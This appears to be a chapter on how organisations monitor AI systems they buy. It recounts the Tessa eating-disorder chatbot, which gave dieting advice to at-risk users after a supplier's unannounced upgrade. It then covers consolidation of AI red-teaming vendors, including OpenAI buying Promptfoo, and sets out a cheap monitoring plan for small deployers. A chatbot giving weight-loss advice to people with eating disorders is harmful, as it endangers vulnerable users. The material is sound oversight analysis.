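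These figures don't distinguish a company whose employees read the AI's output from one that pays a supplier to watch a dashboard, because both would say they monitor their systems. The suppliers may not be monitoring them either. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites research by Dolin and colleagues, which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

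### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, paid university researchers to develop Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. A company now called Cass ran it. The researchers wrote Tessa's replies in advance because they did not think AI was ready to write its own answers for people at risk.

Reviewers read transcripts of the chatbot Tessa's conversations at least once a month, according to Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The researchers rewrote such replies themselves, without waiting for the company. After many changes, they went through another 26,305 lines of users' comments and found only a few minor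 errors.

The reviewers spent at most 60 hours reading over six months, or less than a second and a half per line. That pace was probably possible only because they already knew most of Tessa's sentences. Reading the output of a chatbot that writes each answer from scratch would take much longer.

In 2022, Cass upgraded its system and gave Tessa a feature that could compose new answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) records both accounts.

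The warnings came from people outside NEDA. In October 2022, Tessa told Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws said these lines were scripted and unrelated to the new feature, but one of Tessa's designers denied that her team had written them. If NEDA had asked the designers in October, it would have learned that Tessa contained text they did not recognize.

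Rauws also said that NEDA itself reported an unsuitable answer from the new feature in early 2023. Thompson did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, somebody at the charity had already seen an answer that the designers could not have written, and word of it never reached the person in charge.

On March 31, 2023, NEDA told the five employees of its telephone helpline that it would lay them off in June. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* quotes NEDA's board chair describing a "transition to Tessa," though Thompson later said that the decisions to close the helpline and to use Tessa were separate. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked the chatbot how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories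 a day than she burned. She sent NEDA screenshots, and NEDA took Tessa down within 24 hours.

NEDA clearly had one of the four parts of safety competence, the ability to act. It had no way to find out that its supplier had changed the product, and no habit of checking what the product said afterwards. Someone who knew the subject exposed the problem by typing one question. The helpline's employees could probably have done the same without any knowledge of AI. Nothing suggests that NEDA ever employed people who could test chatbots, so it did not lose that skill by outsourcing. But it was about to lose the employees best able to recognize a harmful answer.

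### When the model and the tests come from one company

Deployers can buy software to test the AI systems they have bought, but fewer independent companies now sell such software. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought CalypsoAI. SecurityWeek tracked 426 security mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which only 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before.

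None of those four buyers sells a leading AI model, so none has flaws in such a model to hide. OpenAI (2026), which does sell such models, announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the company's technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents. Promptfoo's software automatically attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses, and large companies use it on applications built with many developers' models.

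A bank that runs its agent on Frontier could test it after every change without installing anything. But OpenAI would then supply the model, the platform and the tests, and it would have little to gain from finding serious faults, like the security provider that looks for breaches of its own defenses. Even with the best intentions, engineers who work on both the model and the tests might overlook the same kind of failure in each.

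Promptfoo's license limits the danger. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that OpenAI promised to keep the software open source, so anyone can read the code, change it, or keep using an old version. A bank with one capable engineer could run the same attacks on a competitor's model and compare the results, but without one it would depend on whatever report the platform produced.

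This dependence makes ordinary vendor lock-in worse. If a bank's test questions exist only on the developer's platform, the bank loses them when it leaves, just when it needs them to compare other models.

Hospitals can buy AI from companies other than their records supplier, which limits their dependence on a single supplier. If the sepsis model in a hospital's records system misses patients, the hospital can switch off the model and buy another, without the great expense of replacing the system. Richwine and colleagues found that in 2025, 88% of hospitals that used AI had at least one tool from a company other than their records supplier.

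### When a small deployer should trust its supplier

A small organization may well be safer with a good supplier than with any team it could hire. A credit union with 40 employees can't attract someone who has tested dozens of AI agents by attacking them, and if it did, that person's resignation would end the program.

Small deployers also have too little data to test a model reliably. Suppose a rural hospital has 35 sepsis cases a year and its model's true detection rate is 60%. A test on one year's cases could easily give a rate anywhere from 44% to 76%, so even an excellent statistician could not tell a good model from a mediocre one. A supplier that pooled the records of 30 such hospitals would have 1,050 cases and could measure the average detection rate to within about three percentage points. The supplier could also notice within days that an update had made the model worse everywhere.

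The supplier's average may still be wrong for a particular hospital, as results from the nine hospitals in one network show. A small deployer can contribute knowledge of where its own situation is unusual, and it doesn't need a data scientist to use that knowledge.

Suppose one in 100 of the credit union's customer conversations mentions a death in the family, and the agent gives bad advice in a tenth of those and in no others. That is one bad conversation in 1,000. An employee who reads 200 random conversations a month has an 18% chance of seeing a bad answer that month. An employee who searches for conversations that mention a death and reads just 30 of them has a 96% chance, but someone has to know that those conversations are worth checking.

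Reviewing 30 conversations a month at five minutes each takes two and a half hours. The same employee could keep a list of 40 questions with agreed answers and put them to the agent after every update, which might take another two hours. The credit union can do this only if its contract entitles it to full conversation records and advance notice of changes. NEDA and Cass disagreed about whether their contract had allowed the change to Tessa.

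The credit union also needs a manager who can switch the agent off the same day, and an employee who receives every complaint about it. Customers will find some failures before the staff do. Ostroff's complaint shows that little is gained if the supplier only deletes the offending sentence, so the employee should ask why the agent gave the answer and then try similar questions.

This work takes roughly five hours a month, plus the time spent on complaints. It would probably have caught Tessa's dieting advice. It would not catch a skilled attacker, so the credit union should buy tests for that. It would also miss a gradual drift of poorer customers into expensive credit, so the credit union should ask its supplier for figures on it. The work would not teach the employee to judge a technical red-team report, and the credit union will need someone who can do that before it lets the agent move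 money.
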